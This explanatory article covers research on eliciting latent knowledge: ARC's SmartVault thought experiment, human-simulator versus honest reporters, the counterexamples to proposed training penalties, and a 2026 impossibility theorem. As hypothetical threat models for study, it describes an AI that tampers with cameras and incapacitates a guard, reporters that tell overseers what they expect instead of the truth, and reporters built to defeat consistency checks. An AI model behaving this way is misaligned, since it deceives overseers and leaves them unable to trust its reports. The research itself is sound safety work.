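# Eliciting Latent Knowledge from One AI Agent and from Many

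## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, rather than what its overseers expect to hear. The name comes from work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on AI alignment theory. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem for a single model answering a human's questions.

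Latent knowledge is information that a model has and uses but that its overseer cannot observe directly. The overseer is the person or system that asks the questions and judges the answers. It may lack the data, or it may have the data but be unable to interpret it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its laser distance readings to a human operator. Both receive the same readings, but only the drone's AI can tell from them how large an object is and how far away.

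A modern model acquires its knowledge through training rather than having it written in by hand. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it does well at some task, and whatever it has learned about the world stays in those numbers. People can also train it to answer questions, but they can reward only the answers that look right to them. This is a difficulty for any plan that relies on an AI system's honesty to make it safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which sets out one such plan, counts ELK among the fundamental objections to the approach, because a guarantee about a model's outputs covers very little if those outputs need not match its beliefs. Its proposed design makes the system put its hidden reasoning into plain sentences, which helps with whatever the system can verbalise but leaves the rest of the problem open.

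### The SmartVault

ARC explains the problem with a story about a diamond kept in a building called the SmartVault, which has a camera and many locks, traps and other devices for stopping thieves. The owner can watch through the camera, but an AI operates the devices because the right combinations are too complicated for the owner.

This AI contains a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video is rated highly. The ratings come from another model, trained to imitate how human judges rate predicted videos, so that the search can evaluate more plans than people could watch.

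The search therefore ranks plans by the picture, and some plans produce a good picture even though the diamond is gone. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the simplest case, in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the front of the lens. The thief succeeds without outwitting the AI, because the search rates a plan that lets the photograph go up as highly as a plan that stops the thief. In an earlier version of the story, in Christiano's essay *My research methodology*, the search ranks the faked picture highest, because a fiction can look better than any future the AI could actually bring about.

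Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras and other sensors is sensible, but they do not want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable system may find plans that defeat all the sensors at once, and an owner who has to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position. A guard who goes into the vault and writes a report on what he finds also counts as a sensor. In the case that worries ARC most, the SmartVault, probably acting together with other AI systems, incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself.

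The missing fact is somewhere in the predictor's computation, though. To forecast correctly that the picture will stay the same after the thief has left, the predictor must take account of the photograph. Otherwise it would forecast an empty pedestal. If an overseer could ask "Is the diamond still there?" and get an answer drawn from that computation, they could reject every plan that fakes the picture, without understanding how the fakery worked.

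### Two kinds of reporter

The reporter is the part of the system that answers such questions. In ARC's design, it is a second output, or "head", on the predictor's own neural network. It reads the predictor's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. The reporter therefore has access to everything the predictor has worked out, but whether it uses that information depends on how it is trained.

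Training a reporter requires questions with known answers. ARC's baseline method is to collect scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, for instance because a weak AI is running the vault and any tampering it attempts is obvious. People label these scenes and train the reporter until its answers match the labels. The hope is that it will also answer correctly in scenes that people cannot follow.

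To show how the hope could fail, ARC supposes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a probability for each of its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. When the values of some nodes are known, the rules of probability give the probabilities for the others.

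A small net of this kind, with invented numbers, shows how the problem arises. The human's net has three nodes: whether the diamond is gone, whether a photograph covers the lens, and whether the camera shows a diamond. The human puts the chance of a theft at 1 in 100 and thinks that 1 thief in 100 would cover the lens. The probability that the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there is then 0.99, and the probability that it shows one because a thief has put up a photograph is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. On seeing the picture, the human should put the chance of a theft at 0.0001 / 0.9901, or about 1 in 10,000, and so reasonably concludes that the diamond is safe. The predictor has the same picture, but it also has a working model of what the vault's long and unreadable sequence of actions does, and in its net the probability of a theft is close to 1.

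The nodes of the two nets may differ as well. In ARC's illustration, the human has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there. A reporter could search these points for the diamond and set the human's node to match. A reporter that puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms in this way is called a direct translator. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, calls this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. The mapping is hardest under ontology mismatch, where the two sets of concepts differ so much that no simple translation exists.

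Training may instead produce a human simulator. This reporter takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, runs them through a copy of the human's net, and gives the answer a human would reach. With the photograph over the lens, it answers that the diamond is safe, even though the predictor's activations, which it could have consulted, contain the theft. In ARC's formulation, the direct translator fills in the human's net with what the human should believe, while the human simulator fills it in with what the human would believe. The human simulator needs no motive or plan to deceive, since it is one of the functions that fit the training data.

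The overseer can also be a machine. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for any agent that says what its evaluator, human or machine, would believe.

### How training can favour the wrong one

Suppose the training set holds 1,000 correctly labeled scenes. A direct translator matches every label because the predictor's latent knowledge includes what happened in these easy scenes. A human simulator does too, because a human can see what happened.

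Now suppose a stronger AI runs the vault for another 1,000 scenes, and in 30 of them the diamond is stolen in a way that no human could detect from the video. If the predictor has worked out what happened each time, the direct translator is right about all 1,000 scenes. The human simulator is right about 970, or 97 per cent, but it misses all 30 thefts, which are the cases for which anyone would want a reporter. An overseer judging by the video would mark the human simulator correct on all 1,000 scenes and count the direct translator's 30 reports of theft as false alarms.

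Suppose the human mislabels 5 of the 1,000 scenes in the training set, say by overlooking the same kind of reflection each time. The human simulator reproduces the oversight and still matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 995. Training favours the reporter that matches the labels better, which is now the human simulator. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about a language model corrected by its users. Once a single label is wrong, the rule "tell the questioner what the questioner thinks is true" fits all the examples and the rule "tell the truth" does not. The mistakes have to follow a pattern, because a reporter could match a random slip only by memorising the scene. For learnable mistakes, Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent capable enough to do the task optimally will be the evaluation simulator.

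ARC nevertheless focuses mostly on the case with perfect labels. Christiano and colleagues see several promising ways to reduce labelling errors or make training robust to them, and they expect that a method which reliably produced the direct translator from perfect labels would still work if a few were wrong. They consider the tie at 1,000 each the deeper problem. Because the scores are equal, the outcome depends on the training process's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to arrive at some solutions before others that fit equally well. Nobody knows which solution this bias favours here.

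### Honest answers and true ones

The example assumed that the predictor was right about every scene. Without that assumption, honesty and truthfulness come apart. An answer is truthful if what it says is so, and honest if it is what the answerer believes. Friedl and colleagues make this exact. For a question about some fact Y, the answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the value the agent itself considers most probable, that is, if

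P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

where o is what the agent observes and P is the probability in the agent's own model of the world, which may be mistaken.

If a thief fools the predictor into being 90 per cent sure that the diamond is in place, a direct translator would answer "Yes, it is there", which is honest but false. The human simulator's 970 correct answers are a less obvious case. Each is honest on its own, because it agrees with what the predictor believes. But Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest only if every answer it would give under any conditions is honest, so the simulator's 30 failures mean that it is not an honest agent.

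The goal of ELK is to train a model to be honest, meaning that it reports what it believes. A model with limited knowledge can still report its best guess, but no training method can make it truthful about things it has no means of knowing. Honesty is hard to train because the overseer cannot see the model's beliefs and so cannot reward answers for matching them. The natural substitute is to reward true answers, but the overseer can do this only where they can find out the truth.

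### What counts as a failure

A reporter can give a bad answer for innocent reasons, so ARC sets three conditions on a counterexample to a proposed training method.

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.
- Its answer is unambiguously wrong. Someone who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs has plainly committed a robbery. Someone who exchanges its carbon atoms one at a time over many years has left a puzzle about what "the diamond" refers to, and ARC sets such puzzles aside.
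- The model knows that its answer is wrong. The clearest sign is a model that correctly forecasts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

ARC does not formally define "know". Informally, a model roughly counts as knowing a fact if some feature of its computation reliably tracks that fact and this tracking helps the model do its task. There is some evidence that current language models have latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be correct, and concludes that models often have relevant knowledge before their outputs reliably express it.

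ARC calls the problem with these limits the "narrow" version of ELK. It covers only questions that already mean something to the person asking, and whose right answer would be plain to anyone who understood the situation, so the model does not have to teach people new concepts. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7", but unknown to both of them, tiny machines in his brain swayed his choice. A narrow reporter may attribute the answer to chance, since Alice had no better explanation in mind. If she asks him for the capital of France and he says "Paris", she does have an explanation in mind, which is that he learned it once and remembers. If machines have replaced the part of his brain that remembers, a reporter that confirms her explanation has failed.

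Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to use powerful AI safely. It is usually clear whether people are alive, fed and free to make up their own minds, and if an AI can keep them that way, they can leave harder questions until they are better informed. They admit that this argument has a gap. Someone could change people's values over several years by means those people do not understand, and a reporter that gives only narrow answers would be allowed to attribute the result to chance. ARC suggests comparing many possible futures that look equally good to the person concerned and distrusting the odd one out, but this proposal is only a sketch.

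### The worst-case standard

ARC also sets an unusually high standard for a solution. Its researchers play a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. One such situation is enough to reject the method, however improbable it is, as long as it is consistent. The solution must be competitive too, meaning that training and running the model with its reporter may take only a little more computation than without one.

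The reason for studying the worst case is that a method that works on today's models might rely on people being able to catch the model giving false answers. Such a method could stop working soon after models surpass people in the areas that matter, leaving little time to find a replacement. In *My research methodology*, Christiano adds that the worst case may also be easier to study, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. ARC concedes in *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research* that this approach may overlook methods that work by exploiting structure real models happen to have.

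Critics object that no real neural network is a Bayes net. ARC agrees, but replies that a predictor could reason that way at least in part, that nothing about an honest reporter should make it fail in such a simple case, and that a messier predictor would probably be harder to translate. This seems a fair defence of using the Bayes net to test a method that is meant to work on every possible model. It is a weaker defence of the test for the models people actually build, on which a method with a known counterexample might never fail. Christiano and colleagues observe that people who expect alignment to go well in practice tend to count on such failures not occurring, or on getting by with weaker AI systems until those systems can help solve the problem. Experiments will have to show whether they are right.

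In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent. Nobody has found one. In 2026, back at ARC as executive director, he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that when a model fails, there is still no way to tell from its activations that something has gone wrong. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which predict a network's behaviour by analysing its computation instead of sampling its outputs. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. The SmartVault's difficulty remains under the new programme. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes telling apart an AI that makes the world good from one that makes its user think the world is good as a real technical problem that ARC has lately neglected.

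### More than one agent

The discussion so far has involved one predictor, one reporter and one overseer. Developers increasingly deploy AI in multi-agent systems, where two or more agents act separately and inform or affect each other. In these systems, facts can stay hidden even if no agent misreports what it knows. The AI company Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups running Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time over 400 trials, while groups running the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. *Systematic Failures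 in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports a similar gap, 30.1 per cent for groups against 80.7 per cent for a single agent with complete information. It attributes the gap to agents that could use facts once they were shared but did not ask each other for undisclosed ones.

These failures to share information are different from the human simulator's failure. But an overseer who questions such a group still faces the same problem as the SmartVault's owner, because the system contains information that the overseer doesn't get. The overseer may also want distributed knowledge, which is what follows from the members' combined information even if no member knows it. In that case, a reporter has no single set of activations to translate. When agents judge each other's work, each agent could also learn to simulate its evaluator's beliefs.

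ARC asked how to get one model to report what it knows. A second question is how the difficulties and remedies change when the knowledge is spread across several agents that communicate with each other. No settled theory covers the second case. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) comes closest to connecting the two, with a formal model of agents that act in one shared reality but hold different beliefs about it. The paper names ELK as a future use for the model, with a human and an AI as the two agents.

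## Why do better training data and penalties on bad reporters fall short?

ARC's baseline method fails because two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, fit the training data equally well. A builder can try to collect scenes on which the two disagree, so that the direct translator, which is the honest one, fits the labels better. The builder can also keep the same data and add a penalty that is larger for the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues tried several versions of both approaches, and for each one they found a situation in which it could fail.

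### How a round of the game goes

In ARC's game, the builder proposes a training method, and the breaker responds with a test case that specifies how the predictor works and how people reason about the same scene. The builder then says what a good reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training might produce instead. The builder can object that the breaker's story contradicts itself and ask for any detail that might expose the contradiction. The breaker needs another case if the objection succeeds, and the builder needs another method if it fails.

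Both players work with rough sketches, as long as they could make them precise if asked. The breaker tries to defeat a whole family of methods at once, and the builder fills in details only if this fails.

Builders can sometimes rule out a counterexample. *My research methodology* describes an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms, which Christiano then notices is impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But a revised story, in which the AI's model is only somewhat more fine-grained than a person's, avoids this flaw and causes the same problem.

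### Labels from people who know more

In the baseline, the person who labels a scene has only watched it. A trusted person could instead operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the scene. ARC imagines a camera with 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. A watcher thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the camera is working. The operator's label records the tampering, so a reporter that simulates the watcher now gets the scene wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. If several operators understand different things, each can label the scenes they understand, and "the human's net" then stands for their combined knowledge.

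The breaker answers with a better simulator, which imitates a watcher patient enough to check for all 100 flaws. This requires no new concepts, since any watcher could follow the operator's plan once someone explained it. Perfect inference would take far too long, so the breaker assumes only that the simulator does as well as it can. The simulator then misses tampering only where the predictor has missed it too, and in those scenes the direct translator is also wrong, so no training scene favours the direct translator any more. The two reporters differ later, when the vault's AI exploits some fact about transistors that no person knows and corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

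The builder next tries to extend what people know. AI assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, while schemes such as debate could keep the assistants honest. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that all of this works. An operator who has learned about the transistors can then exploit them and label the scene correctly.

In this counterexample, people may need more computation than the predictor did to reach the same knowledge. The predictor learned by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its error, whereas people learn by steps they can understand. ARC compares a stronger future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could take much more computation to train. The assistants may therefore use up ARC's small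 allowance of extra computation before they have taught people everything the predictor knows. A reporter that simulates the best-informed human would then be right about every training scene but would miss any tampering that relied on knowledge people had not been taught.

### When the concepts do not match

If gradient descent finds better models than science does, people could try adopting one of its models as their own. Imitative generalization attempts this by searching for the change to the human's net that leads to the best predictions. To compare changes, it trains a function that gives the predictions a person would make after adopting each one. A person using the changed net would then run the vault and label the scenes.

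The plan works only if the new net still has nodes for things like "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, the net that predicts best has discarded these nodes or changed what they mean. People using it could forecast every frame of the video and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was there. This is the most damaging form of ontology mismatch, because the labels depend on concepts that the better model lacks.

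In the easiest mismatch to picture, people think about solid objects while the predictor tracks atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but do not expect so clean a case. A predictor might also forecast events from principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the predictor's internal computation doesn't correspond to any human concept. In 2021 they pointed out that researchers could recognise some of the structure inside large language models but could make no sense of much of the rest.

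People might still work out what the strange net's parts refer to by studying it. ARC compares this to being given the program that simulates our universe, a computer to run it, and a video of ourselves inside it. Discovering the program's rules from scratch might take tens of thousands of years, but matching the running program to familiar objects might take only a few years, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. However, it is hard to say how anyone would recognise it, and a search for any match that agrees with the labels can end at the human simulator again.

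Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* concludes that better data alone probably cannot solve the problem. Training would have to take account of the reporter's internal structure as well as its answers.

### Penalties on the reporter

With a penalty, training minimises

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty,

where λ determines how much the penalty counts. As the two reporters tie on the answers, training should prefer the one with the lower penalty. The builder needs to find a property that always costs the human simulator more.

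Penalizing complexity looks promising because a human simulator has to contain a full model of how people reason about the world, while a direct translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. A builder could even train a separate reporter just to locate diamonds. A direct translator would then have to map only one concept, but a human simulator would still need most of its model of human reasoning.

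The breaker keeps the human's model the same and makes the predictor larger. If the predictor represents atoms, the translator's entry for "person" has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as one, and this definition has no obvious maximum length. ARC gives an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of a few kinds of moving object. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its size grows in proportion to the patterns. The human rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so once the objects are large enough, the human simulator can be simpler than the translator.

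A penalty on computation time relies on the predictor having already worked out what happened. The translator can look up the answer, whereas the simulator must reason through the human's whole net to answer even one question. But in a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, looking up an answer may also take an enormous amount of work. The penalty therefore helps only if the simulator's task gets harder too, and the breaker replies that the training scenes may not require any difficult reasoning. An encrypted message would be hard for the simulator, but it wouldn't favor the translator, which couldn't read it either. The builder would need questions that are hard to answer by simulating a person but easy for anyone who knows what happened.

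Another penalty depends on when the predictor computes the facts that the reporter uses. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. The builder can therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation behind the activations it reads, as well as for its own. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and much later the screen rips. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether a clue will appear in the video.

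The breaker reverses the order of events. A careful thief first rigs the camera so that nobody will ever notice the theft, and steals the diamond only if that works. The predictor can now compute what people will believe before it computes what will happen to the diamond. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. In this case, it would answer "safe" even though the diamond is stolen.

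A direct translator also depends on the details of one predictor. If it detects the diamond by checking whether node 38 matches node 187, it will produce nonsense when attached to a predictor whose nodes represent other things. A human simulator needs only the videos and actions, so it works with many predictors. ARC considers a penalty that rises with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. The breaker's bad reporter evades this penalty by storing a description of its own predictor, quickly checking the attached predictor against it before each answer, and giving nonsense if the two don't match. The description takes little space if a few short rules generate the whole predictor, as in the Game of Life.

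### Checking answers against each other

The remaining penalty compares a reporter's answers across scenes. If two scenes are nearly identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that reports tampering only in that one is suspicious. ARC also gives a less obvious test, based on correlations.

Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft, which it does 1 per cent of the time. The vault also sometimes tampers with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. When its actions include a certain harmless-looking step, such as reading one memory location repeatedly, the true chance of tampering is 49 per cent. The predictor estimates this chance correctly, but people, who can notice the step but don't understand it, still put it at 1 per cent. In these scenes the predictor therefore gives the diamond about a 50 per cent chance of looking safe, while people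 give it about 2 per cent.

The human simulator takes its videos from the predictor, so the diamond looks safe in half of them. It explains each video with the human's net, which treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely. It reports tampering in about 25 per cent of scenes and a successful defence in about 25 per cent, but almost never both, because either one is enough to explain the video. If the two events were independent, both would happen in about 6 per cent of scenes (0.25 × 0.25). The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent, a successful defence in 1 per cent and both in about 0.5 per cent, as independence implies (0.49 × 0.01). The unexplained negative correlation in the simulator's reports identifies it, so penalising that correlation favours the translator.

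A bad reporter could get around this test by starting with the simulator's answers, finding where such a correlation would show, and adjusting the answers to hide it. It would have to identify where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor many times. The breaker suggests that a smaller model would be enough. If the human's net has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might reveal many human mistakes, and the reporter could run it repeatedly with far less computation than direct translation requires.

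### What ARC found most hopeful

Christiano and colleagues considered the penalty on computation time the most promising of these, particularly when combined with consistency checks. A bad reporter has no information about which other scenes a check will include, and there are enormously many possible combinations, so answering honestly might be the way to stay consistent that takes the least computation. ARC believed that some way of cheating would always exist, but it called the argument that cheating would also take little computation "very far from watertight".

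In complexity theory, a weak verifier can reliably check many more claims by questioning two powerful provers who cannot communicate than by questioning one. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two have a much harder time lying because neither knows what the verifier has asked the other. ARC uses this as an analogy to explain why one reporter might struggle to keep its answers consistent across many scenes. The verifier's advantage depends on the provers being unable to communicate, so the analogy extends to a group of agents only if they cannot talk to each other.

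ARC was most excited by a vaguer idea, which was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably be there after eleven. The direct translator's answers meet this expectation because the predictor connects the two facts, perhaps through a strong link between two neurons, while the human simulator's answers meet it because the simulator searches for a story that people would find consistent. If training could favour reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor, producing a consistent story would no longer be enough. ARC admitted that it could not say exactly what a "reason" was or how training should use one. It now looks for mechanistic explanations to answer a similar question.

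ARC also described what it would do if it had to use a powerful AI with little preparation. It would train many reporters, using different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails is likely to repeat what a person would think, so reports of tampering deserve attention even if they come from a minority. This reasoning doesn't hold if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or disagreeing with the others.

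### The 2022 prize

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new training strategies. A proposal had to survive every counterexample already published, but it did not have to solve ELK.

The published counterexamples combine into a single, very difficult test case. The predictor is enormous, but a short description generates it. Translating its concepts into human ones is arbitrarily complicated, while simulating a person takes little computation. The predictor can sometimes predict what people will believe before it can predict what is true. Some tampering leaves no trace that people could ever find and has no recognisable similarity to the tampering they can detect. A new strategy had to work when all these conditions held at once, or come with an argument that some of them were impossible.

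The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also considered. The largest group of winning proposals would reward a reporter for answers that helped a second AI.

Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, so that small changes in the world lead to small changes in its answers. In a series of robberies, for example, a thief might raise a fake screen in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, and the camera misses it. Hardly anything has changed since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator still reports that the diamond is gone. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then suddenly answers that the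 diamond is safe, so a penalty on abrupt changes would expose it.

To apply the penalty, though, the builder has to measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious measure is how much the predictor's activations have changed. The breaker supposes that the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences. Adding the word "not" hardly changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so an honest translation would also change abruptly. Requiring the predictor to use a smoother representation did not solve the problem, because small changes in the world can also have large effects. A slight difference in a ball's speed can put it in a completely different place a few seconds later.

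Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an entrant named "P", proposed compressing the predictor's state before it reaches the reporter. They would train a compressor to keep enough information to answer a large set of questions while discarding what another model would need to reconstruct the video. This should prevent a human simulator from working, since it needs the video to work out what people would believe, but still allow a direct translator, which needs only the facts.

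The breaker moves the simulation into the compressor. While it still has access to the full state, the compressor can compute what a person would believe about every question in the set and store those beliefs in the shortest possible code. The code reveals nothing about the video beyond what the answers imply, and it contains all the human's mistakes. It can be shorter than an honest summary because it leaves out everything that means nothing to people. This counterexample is weaker than many of the earlier ones because the most direct way to build such a code, listing every possible world, would take far too long. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it is being more pessimistic by assuming a shortcut exists.

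### How much a counterexample proves

A successful counterexample doesn't establish how likely its situation is. When the Alignment Research Center announced the prize, it said such cases "may or may not come up in practice". *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the method, warns against mistaking the breaker's stories for predictions. For example, showing that rewards cannot rule out an AI that manipulates its own reward signal doesn't establish that trained AIs will do so.

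The counterexamples also vary in how much they assume. The operator strategy fails if the AI merely knows something that people don't. The penalty on reporters that work with many predictors fails if a huge predictor has a very short description. ARC notes a complication with this second case, which is that a good predictor must also contain a great deal of information about its particular world, including human psychology. Either failure disqualifies a method under the worst-case rule, but someone choosing what to try on a real model has good reason to worry more about the operator strategy's failure.

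The standard for a plausible failure is deliberately low. In a comment on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah asked how to tell when a failure story is convincing enough to abandon an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. A reader of *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* objects that this habit drives researchers away from simple methods and toward a small, contorted set of solutions. The reader's example is an agent that has already learned about the world from ordinary data and then receives rewards for approaching diamonds. If the first rewards strengthen its concept of a diamond, later training may never create a motive to please whoever gives the rewards. A breaker would reject the method because training might not go this way, but the reader would run experiments to find out when it does.

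The essay answers that experiments are a legitimate move for the builder, but doubts that results from today's systems will hold for much more capable ones. The reader concedes that the problem may be how people usually play the game. Both have a point, since the breaker's cases can show what a safety argument has left out but are a poor reason to stop testing a method that might work.

A prize-winning proposal raised a similar issue. It would train a series of reporters alongside increasingly capable predictors. The first predictor would be so simple that direct translation is the easiest way for its reporter to answer questions, and each new reporter would then need only a small update to stay honest. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor develops a second, unrelated way of forecasting, and adding a human simulator is easier than extending the translation to cover it. Whether real models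 develop this way is an empirical question, and researchers can look for such sudden changes during training.

*elk shaving*, a short and hostile post, calls ELK an "incredibly narrow slice in reasoning space" and asks how trusting a reporter's answer differs from trusting the AI not to deceive anyone. A good argument that the training method produces direct translators would make the difference, but without one the question is fair.

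In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no major theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. If so, experimenters could still use the failed strategies to decide what to measure. For example, the case against penalising complexity depends on translation growing more complicated as predictors get larger, which researchers can test on models of increasing size.

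## What does the 2026 impossibility theorem prove?

ARC rejected training methods one at a time, by describing a case in which each could fail. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl and colleagues instead define what a training strategy is and prove that no strategy in a whole class is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback during training contains no mistakes. The class leaves out some strategies that people might want to use, so the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

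### A diagram for a weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues state their definitions using causal influence diagrams. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to work out which facts a trained system has reason to respond to and which it has reason to influence. A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net with three kinds of node. Chance nodes represent facts about the environment. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and they have no probabilities until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing based on what it observes. Utility nodes give the score. An arrow into a decision node means the agent can see that variable when it decides, and the other arrows run from cause to effect.

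The paper's introductory example is an AI that reports the weather. A simple version, with invented details, has chance nodes for the weather in the developers' town, the weather on an uninhabited island, the satellite images of both places, and the question asked. The decision node is the AI's answer. Arrows run from the weather to the images, and from the images and the question to the answer. The utility node is 1 if the answer earns the reward and 0 otherwise.

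The developers can see the town's weather through the window, so it is observable to them, while the island's weather is latent. During training, an arrow can run from the town's weather to the utility node because the developers can check an answer about the town before rewarding it. No arrow can run from the island's weather to that node, because the developers don't know the island's weather and so can't compute the reward from it. They could still reward answers about the island using their own guess from the satellite images. The island's weather would then affect the reward only through the images and the guess, and any misreading of the images would also affect the reward.

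The AI's beliefs are also hidden from the developers. Friedl and colleagues therefore use one diagram of the environment as it is and another of the environment as the agent believes it to be. Their definition of honesty uses the probability P from the agent's diagram. Truthfulness depends only on the true diagram, whose probability is P\*.

### Capable agents and training strategies

Conditions change after training, so Friedl and colleagues define an agent as something that produces a policy for any set of conditions, such as a rainy season or a faulty satellite. They measure its capability by its regret, which is the expected score it gives up by not following the best possible policy:

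regret = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy].

If the best policy answers 95 per cent of questions correctly and an agent answers 92 per cent correctly, the agent's regret is 0.03. An agent is robustly capable on a set of conditions if it follows an optimal policy in each.

A training strategy consists of an objective that the developers can compute from what they observe, a procedure for collecting data under the conditions available to them, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent. A strategy solves ELK if the trained agent is robustly capable and answers questions honestly, including questions about variables latent for the developers.

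### When the honest answer is the true one

Friedl and colleagues use a football referee to explain how an honest answer can be false. The referee has to decide whether a player is offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. If the linesmen are wrong, a referee who trusts them gives an honest but false answer, and nobody with the same information could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but believes someone has bribed them. This referee honestly overrules a correct report because of a mistaken model of the world.

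Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both kinds of error. Whatever the agent observes, one value of Y must have probability 1 in the true diagram. The agent's regret must also stay below some threshold under a wide range of changes to the environment. When both conditions hold, the agent's best guess is always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

The proof depends on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt (2024). In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they proved that an agent whose regret stays low under enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of it. They did this by showing how to recover the model from the agent's choices.

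In an invented example, an agent has to say "rain" or "sun" without any evidence and scores a point if it is right. Someone tells it that a machine will force rain with probability p and otherwise leave the weather alone. The agent should switch from "sun" to "rain" when the total chance of rain passes one half. If it switches at p = 0.375, the natural chance of rain r must satisfy 0.375 + 0.625r = 0.5, so r = 0.2. Enough tests like this recover all the probabilities and arrows that matter to the score. If the agent's regret δ is small, the errors in the recovered model grow at most in proportion to δ.

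After accounting for these errors, Friedl and colleagues find that the agent's answer gives the true value of Y a probability of at least 1 − Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the diagram. If Cδ is below one half, the agent considers the true value more likely than all the others combined. For example, if C were 20, a regret δ below 0.025 would be enough.

Theorem 4.1 inherits the limits of Richens and Everitt's result. That result holds for "almost all" diagrams, which excludes those whose numbers happen to balance so exactly that a variable never affects the expected score. It also requires that changes in the environment can change the best decision, and that the decision affects the score directly, not by changing the environment. Sorting pictures into categories meets this last condition, and so does a reporter that only answers questions. The AI that operates the SmartVault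 does not, since its score depends on what it does to the vault.

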